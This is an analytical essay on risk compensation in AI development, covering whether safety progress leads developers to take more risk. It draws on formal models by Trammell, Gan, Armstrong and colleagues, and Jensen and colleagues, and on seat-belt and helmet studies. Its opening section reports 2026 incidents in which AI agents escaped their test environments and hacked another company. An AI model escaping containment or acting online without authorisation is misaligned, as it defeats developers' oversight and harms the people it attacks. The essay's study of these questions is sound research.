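The AI industry went through a similar sequence in 2026, with much less harm. On July 22, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure of the incident described earlier, in which models it was testing escaped and hacked another company. Six days later, employees of the leading AI companies published their statement asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing. The statement had 1,134 signatories at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders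 just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). It had 1,386 by mid-September.

On August 26, OpenAI published its findings about the July incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By September 9, Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counted three major incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments and done unauthorized things online. One of them happened during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, so the problem was not confined to one company.

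*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay calling for slower development at 10 a.m. on September 12. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes an AI laboratory, endorsed it an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported its direction at 7 p.m.

Two of the people involved partly support the conclusion that the incidents caused the calls. Amodei gives the July incident as one of two reasons for changing his mind. He acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he argues that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that such agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman had made a similar connection on the day of the employees' statement. ABC7 Los Angeles'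 *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that he said in an interview that the escaped models raised long-term questions, and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself.

The evidence that the incident prompted the employees' statement is weaker. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) mentions no incident. It argues that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. People were making such arguments before July 22. The Next Web traces the statement to Anthropic's call in June for a verifiable way to pause. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had by then compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of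 the Rings*. A photograph in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) shows a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on July 11. It is also hard to organize more than a thousand employees of rival companies in six days. The incident may well have brought in signatures, but the statement would probably have appeared without it.

The September calls have several possible causes. Amodei's other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Just before the calls, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and told the BBC that everyone might soon die if progress did not slow. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) presents this as the immediate background. Berkowitz points to politics. Congressional elections were 51 days away, data centers were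 unpopular, and legislators were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. A voluntary slowdown might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive published an essay proposing that everyone slow down. A slowdown can benefit whoever is ahead. This incentive explains Anthropic's proposal better than its rivals' endorsements of it, since they had less to gain from preserving the current ranking. The three endorsements are not independent evidence of alarm, however, because they all came within hours of the essay and responded to it directly.

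The incidents may also have influenced the companies through political pressure, if news of escaped agents frightened voters and voters frightened Congress. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) treats the calls as a response to a series of incidents, but several of the incidents it lists became public only after September 12 and so cannot have prompted the calls. The incidents probably hastened and strengthened a campaign that was already under way. If OpenAI's test environment had held, Amodei would have had only one of his two stated reasons for slowing down, so better containment would have weakened the case for restraint without removing it.

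Amodei's essay also suggests that misbehaving systems make a pause more useful, in addition to frightening people into slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models, he says, offer plenty of insight into what can go wrong. A technical success that hid the misbehavior without fixing it would therefore make a pause both less likely and less useful.

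Companies can call for restraint without exercising it, but some action that required sacrifice followed these calls. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, the company later paused some of its training, and Amodei proposed legislation in November. Critics still doubted the companies' sincerity. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said the July signatories could just stop. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show they were trying to capture the regulators.

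A refusal would reveal less than Sacks supposes. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sincerely prefers joint pacing still races if it expects its rival to race, so an honest firm would ask for coordination while continuing at full speed, just as a dishonest one would. Accepting inspectors is a better test, because a company that plans to race in secret has more to lose from them than an honest one.

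### When failures produce denial or haste

The argument that danger leads to restraint assumes that people respond sensibly to failures. Soares, citing the pandemic, doubts that they do, and some reactions in 2026 support him. On the day the employees' statement appeared, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tight control of AI would mean abandoning American values, even though Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement. TechRadar reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. The Chinese government dismissed the September calls as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook.

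Failures also have to become public before they can frighten people into restraint, and those who learn of them first may prefer not to disclose them. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about one of the three incidents for many months before announcing it. If companies can keep failures quiet, a bad safety record does not reliably lead to restraint, so improving that record reduces restraint less than the argument implies.

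Haste is a more serious possibility than denial, because it would reverse the effect. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." To someone who thinks this way, an incident in which AI agents break into well-defended companies is both a reason to worry about control and proof of what such agents could do to an enemy. John Strand, a security specialist interviewed by TechRadar, compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, where he said the consequences eventually became serious enough for rival nations to start talking about limits. His comparison allows for restraint after a period of haste, but this is reassuring only if the world survives that period.

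The model can represent both reactions, although Fudenberg and Koh do not use it for this purpose. Suppose two firms estimate the hazard at 4% and are racing. An incident raises their estimate to 6%, which is above the 5% cutoff, so pacing becomes possible. But suppose the incident also convinces them that AI is more valuable than they thought, and that racing together would raise their profits by 14% a year instead of 10%. The cutoff then rises to 7%, and they keep racing. A frightening demonstration of AI's power therefore encourages restraint only if it raises people's estimate of the danger enough to offset the increase in their estimate of the prize. Failures that make AI look incompetent, such as a system deleting its owner's files, might encourage restraint more than failures that make it look powerful.

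## Whether developers take back safety gains by taking more risk

On a third view, either the common cause or the trade-off can be stronger, and the sign of the correlation depends on how much safety concerns already hold developers back. If a company builds the most powerful system it can regardless of the danger, a better safety method makes its systems safer, because the company has no restraint to give up. But a company that is keeping a system off the market for fear of an accident may release it once an accident looks less likely. This response is *risk compensation*, taking more risk because an activity has become safer.

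The economist Philip Trammell (2024) suggests in *Notes on risk compensation* that AI developers may already have responded to a safety gain by taking more risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Because it makes models more reliable, it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. Trammell built a model of these effects to show when they should be large and when they should be small, but he does not claim to know how large they are.

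### One developer without rivals

In Trammell's model, people outside a company do an amount S of safety work. The company then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either kills everyone or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

exp(−C/S)

Doubling both capability and safety work therefore leaves the risk unchanged. The company's payoff is zero if the catastrophe happens and C + k if it does not. Trammell measures capability by its benefit to the company, so one more unit of C always adds one unit of payoff. The constant k is how much better the company considers life without AI than the catastrophe. Its expected payoff is

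exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the second factor by a proportion 1/(C + k) for each unit and lowers the first by a proportion 1/S. The company stops where these are equal, at C = S − k. (If S is less than k, it builds nothing dangerous, and C is zero.) Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives

exp(−(1 − k/S))

When k is positive, this probability falls as S rises above k. The table shows the results for k = 1, first with no upper limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

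| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 3 | 78% |

When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the company expands until C + 1 has also doubled, which raises C from 1 to 3. Risk goes up because capability triples while safety work only doubles. The chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%, whereas it would have risen to 78% if the company had kept C at 1.

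The *offset* is the share of a safety gain that people take back by changing their behavior. An offset of zero means they change nothing, 100% means they cancel the whole gain, and anything higher means the safety work backfires. In this example, survival should have risen by 17 points but instead fell by 13, an offset of nearly 180%.

The value of k determines whether the offset is above or below 100%. A company that considers life without AI exactly as bad as the catastrophe has k = 0 and chooses a level of risk that leaves a 37% chance of survival, however much safety work others do. Safety work would raise the chance of survival only if the company considered life without AI even worse than the catastrophe. This pattern does not require the exponential formula. If the chance of survival is instead 1 − C²/S, a company with k = 0 always chooses a two-thirds chance of survival.

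Trammell compares safety work to a better way of growing carrots. When carrots become cheaper, a shopper buys more of them, but may buy more or fewer potatoes. Capability is the carrots and survival is the potatoes. Safety work lets a company have more capability at the same risk, so it chooses more capability, but whether survival also rises depends on what the company wants.

The limit on capability produces the U-shape in the last column. At some point, a more powerful or more widely deployed system would bring the company no further benefit even if it were perfectly safe. In the example, the company reaches that point when S is 4, and all further safety work goes toward raising the chance of survival. Trammell compares this to air travel. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Once planes were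 safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. He expects the real curve to be smoother than the one in this example, with companies still offsetting a little of each safety gain even near the limit.

A company on the falling side of the U is not necessarily making a mistake. As safety work rises from 1 to 4, the company's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.9, because it prefers a 47% chance of very valuable technology to certain survival without it. Someone with the same preferences would welcome the safety work. But other people may value survival more highly, perhaps because they care about future generations or expect little benefit from AI. So "safety work backfires" means here that it lowers the probability of survival, not that it makes everybody worse off.

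### Wrong estimates and safety that does not scale

The company in the table knows exactly how much safety work protects it. Suppose instead that research raises S from 2 to 3, but the company thinks S has reached 4. It chooses a capability of 3, and its probability of survival drops from 61% to 37%. If it had judged the progress correctly, it would have chosen 2, and the probability would have dropped only to 51%. If it had not noticed the progress, it would have stayed at 1, and the probability would have risen to 72%.

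AI developers seem at real risk of overestimating how much a method improves safety, since it can remove the visible failures and leave others in place. *When is AI safety research harmful* adds that such overestimates are more likely if AI systems gain abilities in large jumps, because a little safety work could then make each system look safe until the next jump. For developers who underestimate the danger, Trammell therefore recommends model evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it might fail. These evaluations can make developers more careful without making greater capability easier to pursue.

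The effect of safety work also depends on which systems it protects. The table assumes that it protects very capable systems as well as modest ones. Suppose instead that researchers start from S = 2 and find a method that halves the danger, but only for systems with a capability of 1 or less. The company is already at 1 and would lose the new protection if it went further, so it stays there, and the chance of survival rises from 61% to 78%. Trammell therefore favors safety work that protects the system a developer was going to release anyway, but not the stronger one it was holding back. He acknowledges other reasons to work on the most capable systems, including that much less work goes into them. A field that only protected modest systems would also have nothing ready when developers moved on to stronger ones.

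Compensation also takes time. In Trammell's model, the company sees the finished safety work before it chooses C. If the company fixed its plans first and outsiders then added safety work, the added work would be a pure gain. Real companies fall between these cases because they revise their plans only occasionally, and the added safety work lowers risk until they do.

His model leaves out the possibility that a company responds to a safety gain by doing less safety work itself. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that outside funding is much less useful when it pays for something an AI company would have produced a couple of months later. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a similar problem in a model where a general-purpose developer builds a system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use.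 A weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the system less safe. A natural explanation is that the first developer leaves safety work to the one who is legally required to do it. Suitable standards for both developers raise safety and performance above their unregulated levels.

### Competition and the limit of performance

Competition gives a company another reason to use a safety gain to increase performance. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled this in a 2022 working paper, and Modeling Cooperation, a research group, turned their model into an interactive web tool. In the model, a curve shows the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough moves the curve so that every level of performance becomes safer. Each company can then keep its old performance and gain the extra safety,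 or move along the new curve to a more capable and riskier system that might beat its rivals.

Competition can push companies so far along the curve that the safety gain disappears. But a company already at a *performance boundary*, where any further performance would be prohibitively expensive, keeps the whole gain because it cannot convert safety into performance. Safety research helps most with companies that care little about safety, since they tend to be at this boundary already. With somewhat cautious companies, small improvements may do nothing for overall safety or may encourage recklessness. Only a large enough improvement brings them to the boundary, after which the risk falls. This pattern resembles the right-hand side of Trammell's U.

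The two models differ on how bad the response can get. Modeling Cooperation describes an increase in total risk as possible but highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins the competition. In Trammell's model, the risk rises even without competition if the company is far from its limit and k is positive. But his result also assumes an improvement that works at every level of capability. If most real safety methods weaken as systems become more capable, an offset above 100% should be rare in both models.

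Modeling Cooperation's model also keeps the boundary fixed, although safety progress might encourage researchers to develop technology that pushes it outward. The group expects companies to take back some of the safety gain in that case, but less than companies far from the boundary would. The effect on total risk also depends on which company becomes safer. In the model, total risk can fall if only the leading company becomes safer, or if a company that is behind becomes safer when the leader is already at the boundary.

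*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers states, instead of companies, deciding whether to use a risky new technology before they have learned to control it. If the rivalry is moderate, or the weaker state is far behind, the weaker state avoids the technology unless it catches up. If the rivalry is bitter and the weaker state is close behind, it uses the technology anyway to gain an advantage, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe conclude that when the competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or even reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer. This again depends on restraint, because a safety improvement can only tempt a state to use a technology it has so far avoided.

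Better technology can also lead to more caution. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a reasonable developer in a hurry. If each gain in usefulness is worth less to the developer than the last, progress in capability makes it willing to give up more for safety. Redwood Research warns that models of this kind work when a developer decides whether to adopt a safety measure by how much usefulness it would lose, and work badly when politics inside or outside the company matters more.

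### A race with numbers

Gan quantifies how companies that are already racing respond. In the model, three companies divide their computing power (*compute*) among research that makes AI more capable, safety research, and serving customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and each company chooses how much goes to capability research. Safety knowledge builds up each month and reduces the danger of every later system. A slower company therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at each level, which adds danger.

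If the companies avoid a catastrophe, half of the industry's value goes to a single winner, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5. At full speed, each company puts 50% of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

A company in this race accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points. Another 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, and the rest comes from the ordinary preference for earlier income. When safety research becomes more productive, less hazard remains, so a month of delay usually removes less of it. The companies then speed up until another month of delay would again cut the hazard by 8.3 points, or until they run out of compute.

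The next table gives Gan's results when safety research is more or less productive than in the baseline, with the offset added for cases where it is more productive.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if capability research stays at 50% | Capability research the companies choose | Resulting risk | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 × baseline | 86% | 95% | 89% | |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | |
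| 1.25 × baseline | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 × baseline | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 × baseline | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The companies offset between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, so the risk still falls substantially. The offset is smaller at twice the baseline than at one and a half times because 5% of compute is reserved for safety, which prevents the companies from putting more than 95% into capability research.

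In the first row, the companies respond to more productive safety research by slowing down rather than taking more risk. When the research is unproductive, a month of delay adds little knowledge, so they race as fast as they can. Raising its productivity to the baseline makes waiting worthwhile. The risk then falls by 14 points, compared with 11 if their research share had stayed at 50%.

Gan also considers a rule that makes every company give safety research 25% of its compute instead of 5%. The companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers. The risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. If they had kept capability research at 50%, Gan's formulas imply the risk would have fallen to about 46%, so the companies' response again cancels about a quarter of the reduction. A binding limit on capability research lowers the risk far more in this model.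 With safety research still at 25%, a common limit chosen to maximize the companies' joint payoff gives a risk of 4.1%.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In the model, its audits can reduce the risk by increasing safety effort or making it more productive, but they don't change how much each company gains from going faster.

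These inputs are illustrative, as Gan says. The 75% risk, the 18-month race and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would put half of their compute into capability research. The companies pick one research share for the whole race and cannot choose how much compute goes to safety. If they could, they would move all the compute that serves customers into safety, because the payoff leaves out revenue earned during the race. The offset of a quarter to a third therefore comes from one scenario and is weak evidence of the offset's size in the real industry.

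Gan's companies race from the start, which helps explain why they offset well under 100% of the safety gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms that switched from pacing to racing after the hazard fell had been holding back completely, and over ten years they offset the entire gain. Both results fit the claim that developers offset the most when they have the most restraint to give up.

### Drivers, racers and cyclists

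Most of the evidence on real people comes from road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety devices, such as seat belts, that American law had begun to require in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number he projected from earlier trends and concluded that drivers had offset virtually the whole benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased. Some economists call risk compensation the Peltzman effect.

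Later studies with better data mostly did not find that drivers take back safety gains by taking more risk. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, followed belt use and traffic deaths in every American state from 1983 to 1997, when all except New Hampshire made belts compulsory. A belt protects only the person wearing it, so if belted drivers become careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in those deaths, and the laws were associated with 4% to 6% fewer deaths among people in cars. The benefit of wearing a belt was smaller than the government's road safety agency had assumed. Careless driving could explain part of that shortfall, but it should then also have increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

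In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reproduced the original estimate, then added data up to 2019 and used statistical methods that allow a law's effect to differ between states and over time. They found that laws letting the police stop a driver just for not wearing a seatbelt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars.

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. Ten of the 23 linked helmets to safer cycling, probably partly because cautious people are more likely to buy one. As with the hospital patients in the earlier example, a simple comparison can therefore mislead. Comparing riders with and without helmets may hide some risk compensation.

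Gamble and Walker (2016) avoided this problem in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* by assigning each participant a helmet or a baseball cap, which they presented as a mount for an eye tracker. Participants with the helmet scored significantly higher on laboratory measures of risk taking and of the desire for intense experiences. But the helmet could not have protected them from the risks in the laboratory, so, unlike Trammell's company, they were not trading safety for some other benefit. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought ideas of safety to mind. If they are right, visible safety measures could make people bolder about dangers that the measures do nothing to reduce, though a laboratory task is very different from a decision to release an AI system.

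Other results are also mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier statistical summaries, reports that correcting for possible risk compensation barely changed the estimated benefit of helmets.

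Motor racing is the main exception. Trammell cites two studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, as especially strong evidence of a large effect (Sobel and Nesbit 2007; Pope and Tollison 2010). Sobel and Nesbit found that drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Racing records suit this research because they link accidents to particular drivers and cars, whereas statewide totals could hide small changes in behavior.

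Trammell's model could explain the difference. A commuter who ignored all danger would save only a few minutes, but a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, so the racing driver gives up much more by being careful. This explanation fits the evidence, but Trammell knew the evidence when he proposed it, and two kinds of driving are a small sample.

Frontier AI companies look more like racing drivers than commuters, since they have close rivals and a small lead may be worth a lot. But both kinds of driver see crashes and can correct a mistaken sense of safety, while a developer might get no second chance after the worst kind of AI failure. The road studies also mainly cover drivers, whereas the important responses in AI would come from the equivalents of car makers and regulators. Once seat belts were common, car makers might build faster cars and regulators might raise speed limits.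 Such changes come slowly, so a study of the first years after a new law could easily miss them.

Still, safety engineers in most fields have paid little attention to risk compensation, and their work has usually made people safer. Trammell himself expects compensation to be only partial in most cases. Anyone who expects AI developers to take enough extra risk to outweigh a safety gain needs a specific reason, such as heavy restraint among developers that a new safety method would end.

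### Whether there is restraint to relax

The main objection in the discussion under Trammell's post was that developers might not be holding back at all. One reader replied in 2024 that nobody was showing meaningful restraint, and that the world might carry on at full speed until it reached "death or glory." In that case, safety work would simply reduce risk, because developers would have no restraint to give up in response. Trammell largely agreed about the present. He thought this might well change once developers could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks, because they would then have a reason to hold back.

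AI development was somewhat more restrained by late 2026, after OpenAI's training pause and the September calls for slower development. Safety progress could now reduce that restraint by shortening a pause or weakening support for a rule on speed. But companies that are still developing as fast as they can cannot speed up in response. Added risk-taking probably offsets more of the gains from safety work than it did in 2024, and the offset could grow if governments or companies start to limit speed seriously.

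The same reader argued that safety work also helps people agree about the danger. In a restrained world, the threat comes from whichever developer is most optimistic, and research that gives everyone a similar picture of the risk makes such outliers less likely. Trammell's formulas can show how much this might matter. Suppose several companies have k = 1, S is really 2, and only the most capable system endangers anyone. The cautious companies believe S is 1 and build nothing, but one optimist believes it is 4 and chooses a capability of 3. The chance of survival is 22%. If research convinces everyone that S is 2, the companies choose a capability of 1 and survival rises to 61%. If the same research also raises S to 3, and everyone knows it, they choose 2 and survival is 51%. In this last case the companies respond to the higher S by taking more risk, but survival is still more than twice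 as likely as before the research.

This benefit depends on what people learn from the research. Tests that show how a system fails, or how much a safeguard helps, can bring estimates closer together. If a method's inventors oversell it and only some companies believe them, estimates can move further apart.

### Measuring the offset in AI

Trammell asked his readers for estimates of risk compensation in areas that might threaten human survival. They offered arguments but no measurements, and direct evidence about AI developers still seems to be missing. Some recent work concerns users instead. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a field study of whether risk warnings, given to 45 people while they used chatbots, changed their awareness of the risks and how they used the chatbots. Such a study can show whether people respond to perceived risk, which compensation requires. To measure how much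 of a safety gain users take back, researchers would also have to make the chatbot safer, tell some of the users, and see whether those users trusted it with more dangerous tasks.

The main difficulty in studying developers is knowing what they would have done without the safety improvement. The best evidence would be a company's plans from before the improvement, showing which systems it intended to train or release, when it intended to do so, and how risky its staff thought they were. Researchers could compare these plans with what the company did afterward. If a new safeguard halved the estimated risk of a planned system, and the company then released a stronger system with three quarters of the original risk, it would have offset half of the safety gain.

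Plans change for many other reasons, especially when AI is advancing quickly. A comparison would be more convincing if some companies got the new method earlier than others, or if it worked on only one type of system. Researchers could then see whether the companies that had it moved more compute into capability research, shortened their testing or released systems sooner. They would need to watch for several years, because Trammell's lag would make the early results look too good.

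Researchers could also look at harms that a safeguard does not prevent, as the seat-belt studies did. For example, better filters against requests for help with biological weapons do not stop an agent from escaping its test environment. If the filters made a company confident enough to deploy more capable agents, escapes might become more common even as weapons-related misuse declined. Serious incidents are rare, so most of the data would have to come from near misses and internal test results.

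Experiments could test the mechanism on a small scale. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had online participants play rival companies and set the maximum risk of a private setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. Researchers could run a similar game, lower the danger partway through, tell only some of the players, and measure how much of the gain they took back. Starting some groups under heavy restraint and others at full speed would also test the claim that the offset depends on restraint. Participants playing for small sums may not behave like executives, though, so companies' own records would remain the better source. The auditors promised in the White House accord may see such records, but the accord does not require anyone to publish what they find.

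## Whether costly safety makes competition between developers more dangerous

A safety method that works can do little good if it slows down the developers who use it. Suppose a method adds two months to the development of each new system. A developer that adopts it alone gives its rivals two months to catch up, and may have to choose between dropping the method and losing the race. Developers may therefore not use such a method at all, although a method that adds little delay may tempt them to take more risk, as discussed above.

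An alignment tax links the adoption of safety methods to competition in two ways. Companies can bear the tax more easily when competition is mild, which by itself would make adoption and restrained competition positively correlated. But a developer that adopts a method with a high tax loses some of its lead, and competition may become fiercer when the leaders are close together, in which case adoption would make restrained competition less likely. Neither effect would occur if the method had no alignment tax.

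### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster. If the winner chose a level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

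A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that one is ahead by 0.6. If the leader chose complete safety, the other team could win with any safety level below 0.4. It would do so, because it prefers a nearly 40% chance of its own success to a rival's success, which it values at zero. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.6. The other team could then win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has nothing to gain, and the leader wins with a 40% probability of disaster.

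If the leader insisted on complete safety anyway, the other team would win and the probability of disaster would rise to about 60%, so one developer's full adoption of a safety method would have made the world less safe. With an enmity of 0.5, however, the other team would value the leader's success at 0.5 and prefer that to a 40% chance of succeeding itself. The leader could then choose complete safety without losing the race.

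When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same safety level, *s*. If a team lowers its level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × e to it. The cost is a higher chance of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost are equal at

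s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ and e both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own recklessness harms it less often, while the gain from skimping on safety stays the same.

The table applies the model's formulas to several cases.

| µ | Enmity | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows all capabilities |
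|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts them to stay ahead. This result counts against having outside evaluators publish what each company's systems can do, but it depends on the details of the model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a later model in which revealing capabilities reduces the risk, except when the rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

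The table also shows the effect of the alignment tax, although Armstrong and colleagues do not use the term. In their model, complete safety reduces a team's capability by one unit. Halving this loss would have the same effect as doubling µ, because only the size of the loss relative to the differences between teams matters. For two teams with an enmity of 1, halving the tax therefore moves the risk from the first row to the third. The leader with an advantage of 0.6 could then adopt complete safety and still win.

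### Players who fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an online experiment on racing, mentioned above as a possible design for measuring risk compensation. Pairs of participants played rival companies for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps.

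Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each for the round, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

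These rules reward a player for being slightly less safe than the other. In a nine-round race with the maximum at 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7.

The main analysis covered 338 people and left out the first round. They chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average, with a rate of 64% when the maximum risk was 10% and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

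The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from an analysis that the experimenters had not planned. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. By that estimate, someone who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. The result is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were slightly more likely to choose it again, according to the estimates.

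The rival's last move predicted behavior better. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival had chosen it. The link was weaker, and only borderline significant, in a version that gave each pair its own baseline. If developers behave like this, both carelessness and visible restraint could spread from one company to others.

The experiment is a poor test of whether costly safety causes reckless competition, because the experimenters varied only the danger. Every participant had a rival, and the Safe option was always equally slow. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

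### Helping the more careful developer

If careful developers lose ground because safety is expensive, an obvious remedy is to help them pay for it. Jensen and colleagues examined a version of this policy, in which somebody gives a developer cheaper computing power. In their model, developers divide compute between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, but it may also make the system harder to keep safe:

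safety = A × (safety compute)^α / (performance)^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 is a 90% chance of avoiding one. The parameter A measures how productive safety work is, α measures how quickly safety improves with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax and a low or negative θ as a small tax or none.

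Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles the compute it spends on both. If θ is 2, the chance falls to 86%, because the gain in performance adds more risk than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 91%. Cheaper compute for everyone therefore makes two identical developers less safe when θ is above 1 and safer when it is below 1.

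Jensen and colleagues then consider two developers who disagree about how hard safety is. The more careful one thinks it is harder. When only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidizing the careful one is better. But if the careful developer is only somewhat more careful, subsidizing it often makes a disaster more likely.

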